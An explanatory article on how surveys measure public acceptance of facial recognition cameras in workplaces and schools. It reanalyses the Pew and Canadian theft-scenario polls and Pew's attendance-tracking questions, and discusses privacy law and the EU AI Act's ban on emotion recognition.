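# Public acceptability of facial recognition cameras in workplaces and schools: what surveys find and how question wording changes the answers

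## What the cameras do and how surveys measure acceptance

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing their faces with stored records. Employers use it to clock staff in and control doors, while schools use it to check pupils in and watch for people they have barred. Cameras in both places can also supply images to programs that estimate mood or attention. Since about 2015, polling organisations and academics have asked the public whether they accept these uses, with results ranging from majority acceptance to near-total rejection. Much of that variation comes from the questions, which use the same term for different technologies, operators and purposes.

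### From a face to a match score

The software first finds a face in the picture, then usually locates fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and uses them to straighten and scale the image. A neural network turns the result into a template. *The landscape of facial processing applications* (Hupont, Tolan and colleagues, 2022) describes the template as a small feature vector, a short list of numbers that holds the most relevant information about the face. The network is trained to give similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

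The software compares two faces by scoring how similar their templates are. The vendor or the operator sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. Andrejevic (2024), in *Australians like facial recognition for ID*, stresses that the result is a probability, not a definite yes or no. Strictly, the score measures similarity, and only tests on known faces can show how often a match at a given score is wrong. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also rejects more of the right people.

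The chance of a false match depends on the number of comparisons as much as on the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. An impostor who claims to be a particular colleague at a time clock is compared with one template and has a 0.01% chance of getting through. If the software checks a stranger's face against 1,000 stored templates, the chance of at least one false match is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1000, if the errors are independent). For a class of 40, it is about 0.4%.

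### Verification, identification and expression analysis

The law professor Matthew Kugler distinguishes two kinds of face matching in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (2023). One-to-one matching, usually called verification, checks whether the person at the camera is a specific person whose image the system has stored. One-to-many matching, usually called identification, checks whether the person appears anywhere in a set of faces and, if so, where. Expression analysis infers mood, attention or traits from a face, and can do so without identifying the person.

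| Function | What the software does | Workplace example | School example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares a face with one stored template | A time clock checks that the person holding a badge is its owner | An online exam system compares the candidate's face with the photograph on file |
| Identification | Searches for a face in a list | A corridor camera compares everyone who passes with the staff list | A camera at the gate looks for people the school has barred |
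| Expression analysis | Infers mood, attention or traits | Supermarket cameras track whether employees seem happy | Classroom software estimates how attentive pupils are |

Hupont and colleagues note that verification needs some cooperation, because the person has to present themselves and claim an identity. Identification works at a distance and can happen without the person noticing. The distinction is less clear in practice. A time clock that asks for no badge or number has to search all enrolled staff, so it is a small identification system even though the worker stands in front of it willingly. The same is true of a camera that takes attendance by searching a class list.

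In everyday speech, "facial recognition" covers several different functions. ITIF's *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance*, a 2026 opinion piece from a Washington technology think tank that opposes broad restrictions, proposes keeping the term for matching faces against stored templates, and using "detection" for finding a face and "analysis" for estimating something like age or drowsiness. The distinction is sound, though ITIF has an interest in it because it makes time clocks look harmless. Surveys often ignore the distinction and list reading workers' expressions as a use of facial recognition.

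Ordinary closed-circuit television (CCTV) records video, and a person has to recognise who is in it. A manager who wants to know where an employee was on Tuesday has to guess the right camera and hour and then watch the footage. Face matching software attaches a name to each face, so the manager can search by name to find when and where one employee, or the whole staff, was recorded. Because the difference is in the software, nobody can reliably tell the two systems apart by looking at the cameras, and an organisation may be able to add matching to cameras it already owns or run it later on stored recordings.

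People can also easily mistake other computer vision systems for facial recognition. Toyota uses computer vision to study assembly-line movement in its North American plants, and according to ITIF its vendor stresses that the system contains no facial recognition. A survey respondent who objects to "smart cameras" at work may be objecting to the camera itself, the recording, the face matching or the emotion detection, and a single percentage cannot show which.

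### What in a question can move the answer

A hypothetical survey might ask, "Would you find it acceptable for your employer to use cameras with facial recognition to identify staff who steal, if it deletes the footage after 30 days?" Changing almost any phrase in this question may shift the result.

The operator comes first in the question, and respondents probably think of it first too. "Your employer" makes them think of a particular boss, whereas "employers" or "companies" makes them judge business in general. A question about a school may refer to the head teacher, the district, the police officer on site or the firm that sold the system, and people who trust one of these may not trust another.

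A stated purpose gives respondents something to weigh against the intrusion. The purpose might be preventing theft, improving safety, or tracking attendance or productivity, and if a question doesn't give one, respondents have to supply their own. Kugler's American respondents, for instance, were generally comfortable with targeted government uses but often uncomfortable with casual monitoring in public places. Some surveys use trade-off questions, which pair a purpose with a drawback by describing what people would gain or lose if the technology were allowed or limited. Answers then depend on which side comes first and how vividly each is described.

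Survey questions most easily leave out what happens to the footage. A camera that an employer installed to prevent theft can also supply evidence of long breaks, and a school's security system can end up recording lateness. These are secondary uses, meaning uses of footage or face data for a purpose other than the one the operator gave when collecting it. If a question doesn't mention storage and access, respondents react to whatever they assume about them. Even ITIF, which argues against bans on devices, wants rules on retention and secondary uses.

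The verb decides what kind of judgement the survey collects:

- "Acceptable" asks whether the practice falls within tolerable limits. A person can call a camera acceptable without wanting it.
- "Favour" or "support" asks for a preference, a higher bar for someone who is merely resigned.
- "Comfortable" asks about a feeling, often with the respondent as the person on camera.
- "Concerned" counts worries. Someone may be concerned about a system and still accept it, so 60% concerned does not mean 40% in favour.
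- "Should be permitted" is a question about rules. Some people dislike a practice and would still leave it legal.

The answer options also affect measured acceptance. If 40% of respondents choose "acceptable", 35% "not acceptable" and 25% "it depends", removing the third option could put acceptance anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on how the remaining quarter answer. People who choose "it depends" usually have conditions, while those who choose "not sure" usually have no view. When a report merges these two answers, or drops them and recalculates the shares among those who chose a side, a majority can appear or disappear in the published results with no change in opinion.

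Survey results also depend on who answers. A sample of all adults includes retired people, who won't be monitored at work. Parents answer for their children, while pupils answer for themselves. Managers may picture themselves doing the monitoring. In the Australian survey that Andrejevic reports, almost three quarters of respondents said they knew little about facial recognition, so many people may rely mostly on the description in the question.

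Surveys ask about facial recognition cameras in two main ways. A vignette describes one specific situation and asks respondents to judge it. Because the details are fixed, the answers apply only to that situation. A list question asks respondents to rate several uses, each described in a phrase. It covers more ground, but respondents fill in the missing details themselves and may judge each item against the one before. To find out how a particular word affects answers, researchers use a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different wordings. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the wording.

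### Samples and sampling error

A probability sample draws people at random from a population, each with a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster matches them to the population using quotas or weights on traits such as age, sex and education. Matching corrects only for the traits the pollster measures, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more relaxed about handing over data than people who do not.

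Sampling error is the gap between sample and population that arises by chance. For a simple random sample the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people asked. If 54% of 461 people call a camera acceptable, the square root comes to 0.0232 and the margin to about 4.55 percentage points. Pollsters usually quote the margin for an even split, where it is widest, and here that gives 4.6. The plausible range for the population therefore runs from a little over 49% to a little under 59%, which leaves open whether a majority accepts the camera at all.

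Weighting usually widens the margin of error because it makes some respondents count more than others. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect. With a design effect of 1.5, the 461 respondents provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 307, and the margin grows to roughly 5.6 points. Comparing groups requires even more people. If a split-ballot experiment divided the 461 into two halves, the gap between them would have to exceed about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

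The formula for the margin of error is based on random sampling, which opt-in panels do not use, so a margin reported for an opt-in survey is a rough guide at best. Whatever the sample, the margin does not include the effect of question wording.

### Why acceptability matters in law

American courts often decide privacy disputes by asking whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Under this test, which comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged telephone booth, the person must have actually expected privacy and society must be prepared to regard that expectation as reasonable. The Supreme Court extended the idea to public schools in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) and to public workplaces in *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), where it accepted that ordinary office practice can reduce how much privacy an employee may expect. These cases apply the Fourth Amendment,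 which restrains government bodies. Private firms must instead follow state law and, where there is a union, the collective agreement. Labour arbitrators, who settle disputes under such agreements, tend to ask whether the employer had a real need, whether it told the workers and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Canada's federal privacy statute for the private sector limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances.

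Kugler argues that when the law depends on what society finds reasonable, surveys are evidence. The argument builds on work from 1993 in which Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher had people rate how intrusive they found various police methods. For searches outside criminal investigation, courts weigh the intrusion against the government's reasons, and Kugler treats public attitudes as one indication of which should prevail.

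Kugler's proposal for how judges and legislators should use surveys has difficulties. Comfort differs from expectation, since a worker may fully expect to be on camera and hate it. Expectations also follow practice, so an employer who installs cameras everywhere can weaken the expectation of privacy that would have protected its staff. And current doctrine generally treats a face as something a person shows to the public. The proposal is stronger as advice to legislators, who can consult public opinion without a legal doctrine that allows it.

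Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is based on the weak science of reading emotions from faces and bodies, and on the unequal position of workers and students. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, classify the supermarket and classroom examples in the table above as illegal. Software may detect that a person is smiling, but inferring that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. Detecting a driver's fatigue falls outside the ban because fatigue is a physical state. The Commission reads the safety exception as covering only the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use it to justify monitoring for theft. General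 monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify for the medical exception.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and some limits of the ban remain unclear. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* raises the question of whether the ban covers a meeting-transcription tool that can infer emotions as a secondary function.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and remains in force as of late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows the emotion clause and its two exceptions unchanged, alongside new prohibitions on sexual deepfakes. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices.

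The clause covers only expression analysis, not face-scanning time clocks or corridor cameras that identify staff, though data protection law and other parts of the AI Act may still restrict those. The United States has no federal counterpart. According to ITIF, senators reintroduced two bills on employers' monitoring and automated decisions in June 2026.

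## A scenario about thefts at work, asked in the United States and Canada

In early 2015 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 461 adults to imagine that their company had responded to thefts at work by installing facial recognition cameras. A little over half found this acceptable. In March 2020 four Canadian researchers put the same scenario to 3,355 people, and 41% found it acceptable. Headlines about these results leave out some of the scenario's details.

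### Four matters in one answer

Pew Research Center's *Privacy Panel Survey #4 Topline* (2016) gives the exact wording of the question. Several of the respondent's co-workers have recently had personal belongings stolen at work. The employer plans to install "high-resolution security cameras that use facial recognition technology", hoping to catch whoever is responsible and improve security. It can keep the footage as long as it wishes and could use it to track "various measures of employee attendance and performance". Respondents could answer yes (acceptable), no, or "it depends".

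Respondents had to judge four things from those 67 words. One is whether cameras are an acceptable response to theft. The scenario makes them easy to accept because there have been several recent thefts from colleagues, so the cameras would protect the person answering. Staff would have less sympathy for an employer guarding its own stock. Pew did not say where the cameras would go, or whether the company had already tried something simpler, such as lockers.

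To name a thief, the software would have to match the thief's face to one in a database, and the scenario does not specify whose faces the database would hold. If the company used its staff records, it would have to enrol every employee, including the victims, and the system still could not identify a thief from outside the company.

The company alone decides how long the footage stays on file, and a person who would accept a month might well object to ten years. Finally, the company could use the recordings to track attendance and performance, which has nothing to do with the thefts.

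A person can accept or reject each of the four, which makes sixteen possible positions, but Pew offered only three answers. Someone who wants the thieves caught but rejects performance tracking could reasonably have chosen any of them. In the comments Pew invited after the question, one respondent wrote "Security cameras = yes" and, about tracking attendance and performance, "no way". The survey report, *Privacy and Information Sharing* (Rainie and Duggan, 2016), does not include the answer this person chose.

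The comments show that some people who found the scenario acceptable still disliked it, so the 54% who answered yes are not necessarily a minimum for the share who would accept each of its four parts alone. One would be unhappy about it, but reasoned that "the boss is the boss". Another said that a company has the right to know how staff spend paid time, but that facial recognition would probably make them look for another job. For people like these, "acceptable" meant that the employer was entitled to do it.

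The introduction to the scenario also shaped the answers. Pew told respondents that people are sometimes willing to share personal information in exchange for benefits, and asked whether they would do so in each case. The other published scenarios are exchanges of that kind, such as a grocery loyalty card or a car insurance discount for installing a tracking device. The introduction presented the workplace cameras in the same way, although an employee can refuse them only by leaving the job, while a customer can turn down a loyalty card or a discount and carry on as before.

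Short summaries omit most of these details. In their overview, Rainie and Duggan describe the 54% as accepting "monitoring cameras following a series of workplace thefts", which leaves out face matching, storage and tracking. The news site Quartz printed the full scenario under the headline *A majority of Americans would be OK with facial recognition security cameras*. It reported that the 21% who chose "it depends" "weren't sure", but the comments in both countries are full of conditions.

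### The American answers

In Pew's survey, 54% answered yes, 24% no and 21% "it depends", and 1% declined to answer. The figure is often dated 2016 because the report came out on 14 January of that year, but the topline gives the field dates as 27 January to 16 February 2015. The report's charts give the start date as 28 January. The methodology chapter of Pew Research Center's *Privacy and Information Sharing* opens with the same dates as the topline, but later mentions an invitation email of 5 August 2014 and describes this as the panel's second survey. Those details were almost certainly left over from the write-up of an earlier wave, since the topline lists this survey as the fourth.

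The 461 people came from KnowledgePanel, an online panel that the research firm GfK recruits by probability sampling, providing internet access to members who lack it. In January 2014 GfK invited 1,537 English-speaking members to join a smaller panel for a series of surveys. Of these, 935 responded and 607 joined, and 461 of the 607 answered the survey with the theft scenario. They made up 30% of those first invited, and they had agreed to a year of surveys, several of them about privacy. Weighting can correct for their age or income, but not for any effect that a year of questions about surveillance had on their views, and the direction of such an effect is hard to guess.

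Pew gives the margin of error as 5.8 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.6. Acceptance among all American adults could be from 48% to 60%, so a majority is likely but not certain. The 30-point lead of yes over no is far too large to be due to chance.

Acceptance was higher in this scenario than in most of the others. Acceptance of the others was 52% for a website that would hold patients' medical records, 47% for the loyalty card, 37% for the insurer's tracking device, 33% for a class reunion on a social media site, and 27% for a thermostat that records movement around the house. The two-point lead over the medical website is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size. Across the six scenarios, 17% of respondents would have accepted none of the deals and 4% would have accepted all of them, so most people's answers depended on the scenario.

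Rainie and Duggan found no statistically significant differences between men and women, young and old, or richer and poorer respondents on the workplace question. Using the same data, Stark, Stanhaus and Anthony found in *I Don’t Want Someone to Watch Me While I’m Working* that employed women were much less likely than employed men to approve of the cameras. Royer (2021), in a summary of the article under the same title, gives the difference as 49%. If that figure refers to odds, as is usual in this kind of regression, about 43% of women would accept the cameras if 60% of men did. The two results can both be correct, because Rainie and Duggan compared all adults one characteristic at a time, while Stark and colleagues looked only at employees and held other characteristics constant. However, the full sample was only 461 people and the employed group was smaller still, so the size of the gap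 is less certain than its direction.

### The Canadian replication

The Canadian study is by Doberstein, Charbonneau and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Acceptability of Facial Recognition-Enabled Work Surveillance Cameras*. Carey Doberstein, Etienne Charbonneau, Genevieve Morin and Sarah Despatie kept Pew's scenario and answer options and released three surveys with identical questions in March 2020:

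- The polling company Leger surveyed 2,001 Canadians online. The researchers deliberately had it recruit 1,005 people aged 18 to 30, because they wanted to test whether younger adults expect less privacy.
- Mainstreet Research, another polling company, interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 Canadians by telephone, partly to reach people whom web panels miss.
- From the researchers' own panel of federal and provincial public servants, all of them volunteers, 346 of 1,206 members replied.

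Of the 3,355 respondents, 41% found the scenario acceptable, 41% did not, and 18% answered "it depends".

| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded | 27 January to 16 February 2015 | March 2020 |
| Respondents | 461 | 3,355 in three samples |
| Recruitment | Online panel built by probability sampling | Online panel, telephone sample, volunteer panel of public servants |
| Acceptable | 54% | 41% |
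| Not acceptable | 24% | 41% |
| It depends | 21% | 18% |
| Invited to explain | Everyone | Only those who answered "it depends" |

The 41% figure combines the three samples, and Doberstein and colleagues mention no weighting of the total, so it does not represent any real population. People aged 18 to 30 make up 37% of the combined sample (1,228 of 3,355), compared with 17.6% of the telephone sample. Public servants make up 29%, compared with 25% of the telephone sample and 18% of the online sample.

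The two distortions partly cancel out. Younger respondents were more willing to accept the cameras than older ones, so the extra young people raise the total, while public servants were less willing, so the extra public servants lower it. The age effect is larger. If acceptance among under-31s ran ten points above that of older respondents, as the study's regression roughly implies, cutting the young share from 37% to 17.6% would take about two points off the total. If public servants were five points less accepting than everyone else, cutting their share to that of the general samples would add at most half a point. A rough correction therefore puts Canadian acceptance nearer 39% or 40% than 41%.

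That is a small error, and it means pooling cannot explain why Canadians seem more hostile than Americans. A properly weighted sample would probably have shown a slightly wider gap.

The bigger problem with pooling the three samples is that readers can't compare them. Doberstein and colleagues break the answers down by age and by public or private sector, but they give no separate result for the telephone sample, which of the three comes closest to a cross-section of Canadian adults. They also count everyone outside the public sector as a private sector worker, presumably including retired people and others without a job.

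### Possible reasons for the gap

Acceptance differs by 13 points between the two surveys and rejection by 17, while the share answering "it depends" is nearly the same in both. Sampling error could account for about 6 of the 13 points. Something else produced the rest, and the surveys differ in at least five ways.

Doberstein and colleagues note that their result differs from the American one but do not offer a cause. This is sensible, because only using the same questionnaire in both countries in the same month could isolate the effect of nationality. Nationality may explain the difference if, for example, Canadians trust employers less or expect the law to protect them more.

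The surveys are also five years apart. By 2020 facial recognition had become controversial. Doberstein and colleagues mention the scandal over Clearview AI, a company that built a face search engine from photographs on the web, and the handful of mostly American cities that had restricted police use of the technology. American opinion may also have shifted in those years. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 30% of American adults accepted companies automatically tracking employees' attendance with facial recognition, and 41% did not. But that question did not mention thefts, which may explain more of the drop from 54% than the passage of time does.

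The effect of survey mode is harder to judge. All the Americans read the scenario on a screen, but almost a third of the Canadians heard it over the telephone and had to keep two long sentences in mind. The scenario ends with tracking attendance and performance, which is the least popular part and may be the one listeners remember best. A separate result for the telephone sample would have tested this.

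Pew's panel also began with random selection, while two of the three Canadian samples were volunteers. If volunteers are less concerned about data, using them would have raised Canadian acceptance. The public servants are an exception because they joined a panel for academic research, but there are only 346 of them, about a tenth of the total. Even if none of them had accepted the cameras, acceptance among everyone else would have been about 46%.

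A less obvious difference lies in the questions around the scenario. Pew asked respondents to consider a series of deals, each offering a benefit. The Canadians also rated twelve monitoring devices, such as keystroke tracking and access cards, on separate scales for intrusiveness and reasonableness, according to Université Laval's *La surveillance électronique de la performance dans le secteur public*, a summary of a companion article based on the same three samples. UBC News' *Canadians wary of new technologies that allow employers to spy on staff* (2020) reports that most respondents considered the devices unreasonable and intrusive. If those ratings came before the theft scenario, the Canadians reached it after judging how intrusive an employer can be, while the Americans had been thinking about discounts and convenience. Doberstein and colleagues reproduce Pew's scenario and closing question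 but not its introduction about benefits, so the Canadians may not have seen that introduction.

The five years between the surveys and their different questionnaires are the most likely contributors to the 13-point difference, because both would plausibly make Canadians more likely to reject the cameras. The two surveys are not enough to separate these effects from each other or from any effect of nationality.

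### Reasons people gave

Pew asked everyone to explain their choice. Rainie and Duggan print about two dozen comments on the workplace scenario but do not tally them, so readers can see the range of reasons but not how common each one was. Several people who accepted the cameras said the company owns its premises and may protect them as it likes. One person accepted the cameras as long as they covered every department and not just a particular group.

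Many of the comments were about conditions for using the cameras. People wanted to know where the cameras would be, who could watch the footage, how long the company would keep it and how it would be destroyed. One respondent approved of cameras at entrances, in lobbies and at cash registers but not in ordinary offices, and never for judging performance. Another would have accepted the cameras for their original purpose if the monitoring stopped once the company had dealt with the thefts.

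Those who objected often thought the company was using the thefts as an excuse to watch its staff, or that it would store recordings until it had enough to dismiss somebody. A former union steward recalled getting a written warning for logging on before 8 a.m. Some doubted that the system would work. One called it too intrusive because it would capture everyone's face, and too narrow because it would do little to stop the thieves.

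The Canadian survey asked only people who answered "it depends" to explain their answer, so it didn't collect reasons from the 82% who answered yes or no. Doberstein and colleagues mistakenly write that Pew did the same. Of the roughly 600 Canadians who answered "it depends", 465 left a comment. Two people coded each comment independently, and the authors settled disagreements on 30 of them.

The coders worked from a scheme for classifying electronic performance monitoring, meaning the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. The psychologists Ravid, Tomczak, White and Behrend proposed it in *EPM 20/20* (2020), a review of research on the subject, and it sorts monitoring by four characteristics:

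- Purpose is the reason for monitoring, whether the employer states it or employees infer it. The scheme separates performance appraisal, loss prevention and profit; development and training; administration and safety; and surveillance for its own sake, which it labels authoritarian.
- Invasiveness covers how much the employer monitors, what it targets (a person's location, tasks or even feelings), what limits it accepts, and how far employees can control the monitoring.
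- Synchronicity is the timing, meaning when the employer collects data and when employees hear about the results.
- Transparency is how much the employer tells employees about all of this.

The coders put the 111 coded passages that did not fit elsewhere into a residual group. A comment could receive several codes, so the shares below and those of the smaller categories add up to more than 100%. The percentages are taken from the article and imply a base of 470, not 465.

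| Code | Typical condition or worry | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High concern for transparency | Staff should know where the cameras are and what the footage is for | 171 | 36.4% |
| Purpose: administration and safety | The company may use the cameras to catch thieves and for nothing else | 160 | 34.0% |
| Purpose: surveillance and authoritarian | Theft may be an excuse for watching staff | 94 | 20.0% |
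| Purpose: performance appraisal, loss prevention and profit | Security and performance reviews should stay separate | 26 | 5.5% |
| Residual: nature of the thefts | The stolen items should be valuable, or the thefts constant | 20 | 4.3% |
| Residual: type of workplace | Only high-security sites need this | 16 | 3.4% |
| Residual: facial recognition itself | Cameras are fine without face matching | 13 | 2.8% |
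| Residual: use and storage of data | It depends how long the company keeps the footage | 13 | 2.8% |
| Residual: previous measures | The employer should have tried other steps first | 7 | 1.5% |

The codes overlap in meaning, so their ranking deserves little weight. The high-transparency group includes comments such as "If it was only used for security purposes", which is a demand for a limit on use and has little to do with information. Of the 171 people in that group, 143 would accept the cameras on some condition, and 82 of those 143 wanted constraints on what the company could do with the data. An employer who saw "transparency" ranked first and responded by posting a notice about performance tracking would have satisfied few of these people.

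The coders filed the theft comments under administration and safety, although the scheme has a category that includes loss prevention. That makes sense here because the stolen goods belong to employees, not the firm, but someone comparing the study with others that use the same scheme could easily miss this choice.

Other evidence suggests that openness matters to employees. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined earlier studies of monitoring and found that workers' attitudes were more positive where employers monitored more transparently and less invasively. That finding pairs transparency with less invasive monitoring, as the Canadian comments do.

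Only 13 comments explicitly mention facial recognition. Doberstein and colleagues were struck by how rarely it came up, since it was central to the scenario. Undecided respondents may regard it as a technical detail. People who object strongly to face matching may also have answered no, and the Canadian survey gave them no space to explain. Some who complained about attendance tracking or constant observation were objecting to things that face matching makes easier, without naming the software. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the public doesn't mind facial recognition.

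### Two doubtful inferences from the Canadian comments

The scenario states that the company could use the footage to track attendance and performance, so the 26 people who raised performance did not have to suspect the employer of hiding anything. But Doberstein and colleagues write that the scenario "mentioned only one purpose for the camera: to curb theft", which would mean that these respondents suspected the employer of not being fully open.

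The article is inconsistent about whether performance monitoring was one of the cameras' purposes. Its description of the method refers to cameras for both security and performance monitoring. Later it says the scenario only "hinted" at performance tracking, then identifies that hint as the main thing holding back undecided respondents. It could reasonably claim that the company gives theft as its reason for buying the cameras and mentions tracking only as something it could also do. But under Ravid's scheme, a purpose counts whether the employer announces it or employees perceive it, and respondents read about the possible tracking in the scenario.

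The claim that tracking is the main obstacle is probably right, although 26 comments out of 465 do not show it. Better evidence comes from the much larger group of comments coded under safety, where many people would accept the cameras for catching thieves but for nothing else. These people were rejecting the performance clause without mentioning performance.

The mistake affects what the result can show about the law. Doberstein and colleagues compare their 41% with the rulings of Canadian courts and tribunals, which have accepted the threat of theft as a justification for cameras at work, and conclude that the typical worker does not clearly agree. In one of their examples, a 2015 case before the federal privacy commissioner, a government agency said a camera was there to deter theft and property damage and to protect staff, not to monitor performance. The company in the scenario makes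 no such promise, adds face matching and keeps the footage indefinitely, so a worker could reject its plan and still agree with every ruling on theft.

Doberstein and colleagues also suggest that the comments of the undecided indicate which conditions might turn 41% acceptance into a majority, and they advise employers to be clear about the purpose of the monitoring and to match the monitoring to it. The advice is sound, but the arithmetic makes a majority doubtful. Acceptance would pass 50% only if more than half of the undecided came to accept the cameras and nobody who had said yes changed their mind. Adding the 143 people who wanted openness and would accept the cameras conditionally, 4.3% of the sample, brings the total to about 45%. Doberstein and colleagues reach 46% with a similar calculation and concede that most people still do not support the cameras as described.

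The larger problem is looking for potential supporters only among the undecided. People who answer "it depends" can be expected to mention conditions in their comments. The 41% who said no are more than twice as numerous, and the survey did not ask them what would change their answer. Some of them might be easy to persuade. Pew did let respondents explain a no, and several of the objections that Rainie and Duggan print concern tracking or storage while allowing that catching thieves is a fair aim. The undecided Canadians also did not differ significantly from those who refused on the regression's four measures (sector, age, trust in colleagues and trust in people generally). A scenario without the performance clause could therefore win over more people than the comments imply.

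A promise from the company could also win over fewer people, because it would persuade only those who believed it, and a number of commenters in both countries expected the company to break its word. The undecided also wanted different conditions. Some would accept cameras only until the company caught the thief, some only in corridors and at entrances, and a few only without facial recognition, so an employer who met one demand would still leave the others unmet.

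Researchers could settle much of this by randomly varying the details of the scenario. Michael Zimmer and co-authors used this approach in a survey of 645 Americans who worked from home early in the pandemic. Their method, called a factorial vignette survey, varies several details of a situation independently. Including or leaving out each of the theft scenario's four parts would give sixteen versions. With 3,355 respondents, about 210 people would see each version, and researchers could judge the effect of any one part by comparing the half of the sample that saw it with the half that did not. Leaving aside the effect of weighting, a difference of about 3.4 percentage points would be large enough to distinguish from chance.

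## Short questions about employers' use of facial recognition

Most pollsters who ask about facial recognition at work use list questions, which describe each use in ten words or fewer, compared with 67 words for the theft scenario. In 2019, 2021 and 2022, Pew asked American adults about companies tracking attendance, using almost the same phrase each time, and reported acceptance of 30%, 30% and 45%. This pattern comes partly from how Pew counted people who had never heard of the technology, and probably partly from what respondents had read just before the question.

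### The surveys and their wording

Pew ran all three surveys on its American Trends Panel, which is larger than the panel that answered the theft scenario. Pew recruits members at random, at first by telephone and since 2018 by post. Members answer online, and Pew lends a tablet to those without internet access. The response rate for the 2019 survey was 5.1%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out as nonrespondents.

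*More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* (Smith, 2019) reported the first of the three. Between 3 and 17 June 2019, Pew asked 4,272 adults whether it was "acceptable or unacceptable" to use facial recognition in two of four situations. Half judged its use by companies tracking attendance and by police assessing security threats, and the other half judged its use by advertisers and landlords.

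Pew used the wording "favor or oppose" in the two later surveys. The second survey ran from 1 to 7 November 2021, though people often date it 2022 because the report came out that March. The relevant chapter, Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good*, reports only that "about half" opposed attendance tracking, but Pew's *Topline* (2022) gives the exact figures of 30% in favour and 48% opposed. The third survey ran from 12 to 18 December 2022, and its report came out in April 2023. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) gives results for attendance and two further uses.

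Between the first and second Pew surveys, Katsanis, Claes and colleagues asked 2,038 Americans from an opt-in panel about the four situations in Pew's 2019 questions and four new ones (*U.S. Adult Perspectives on Facial Images, DNA, and Other Biometrics*, 2021). In Australia, researchers at Monash University and the Australian National University surveyed 2,006 adults in April and May 2024. Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* reports the workplace result.

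| Survey | Fielded | Who answered | Operative words | Answer options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | June 2019 | 1,879 Americans who had heard of facial recognition | "Companies automatically tracking the attendance of their employees" | Acceptable, unacceptable, not sure | 35%, 47%, 18% |
| Katsanis and colleagues | November to December 2020 | 2,038 Americans on an opt-in panel | Same as 2019 | Acceptable, unacceptable, not sure | No majority either way, about a quarter not sure |
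| Pew Research Center | November 2021 | 5,153 Americans | Same as 2019 | Favour, oppose, not sure | 30%, 48%, 22% |
| Pew Research Center | December 2022 | 11,004 Americans | "Automatically tracking the attendance of their employees" | Favour, oppose, not sure | 45%, 35%, 20% |
| Same survey | December 2022 | 11,004 Americans | "Tracking how often workers take breaks" | Favour, oppose, not sure | 25%, 52%, 22% |
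| Same survey | December 2022 | 11,004 Americans | "Analyzing employees' facial expressions" | Favour, oppose, not sure | 9%, 70%, 20% |
| Monash University | April to May 2024 | 2,006 Australians | Tracking workers' location and productivity (summary, not the question's own words) | Degrees of support or opposition | 16% support |

In 2019 and 2021, fewer people answered the question about attendance than the sample sizes in the headlines suggest. In 2019, 1,879 of the 4,272 respondents answered it, which widens Pew's margin of error from 1.9 points to about 2.9. In 2021, 5,153 of the 10,260 answered it, which widens the margin from 1.6 points to about 2.3. In 2022, the whole sample answered it.

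### People who had never heard of the technology

In 2019 Pew first asked how much people had heard about facial recognition. The 13% who had heard nothing skipped every later question on the subject, but Smith's charts include them in the total. The published percentages are therefore smaller than the percentages of those who answered:

- acceptable: 35% of the 87% who were eligible to answer, or 30% of all adults
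- unacceptable: 47% of 87%, or 41%
- not sure: 18% of 87%, or about 15%

The rounded 30% works out to 34% or 35% of those who answered. Both figures are correct, but they describe different groups. Anyone who quotes 30% as the share of Americans who accept attendance tracking counts people Pew never asked as people who did not accept it. If all of them had said "acceptable", the figure would have been 43%.

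In December 2022, Pew also asked people who had heard nothing about employers' use of facial recognition, which makes a more realistic guess possible. Among these adults, 31% were not sure about attendance tracking, compared with 14% of those who had heard a little and 8% of those who had heard a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of face recognition in the workplace*. If 31% of the group skipped in 2019 would also have been unsure, and the rest would have divided in the same proportions as everyone else, the 2019 result for all adults would be roughly 34% acceptable, 46% unacceptable and 20% not sure.

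Pew asked all respondents in 2021, so its 30% that year is a share of all adults. The estimated share therefore fell by about four points, even though the two headline figures are identical. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points, so the fall may well be real, though small.

Another way around the problem is to leave out everyone without a view, whether they were unsure or skipped the question, and divide the share who accepted by the share who accepted or rejected. For 2019 this gives 42% from the published figures (30 out of 71) and 43% from the topline (35 out of 82). The difference is only rounding.

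| Question | Accept | Reject | Acceptance among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft scenario, United States, 2015 | 54% | 24% | 69% |
| Attendance, 2019, of those asked | 35% | 47% | 43% |
| Theft scenario, Canada, 2020 | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| Attendance, 2021 | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Attendance, 2022 | 45% | 35% | 56% |
| Breaks, 2022 | 25% | 52% | 32% |
| Facial expressions, 2022 | 9% | 70% | 11% |

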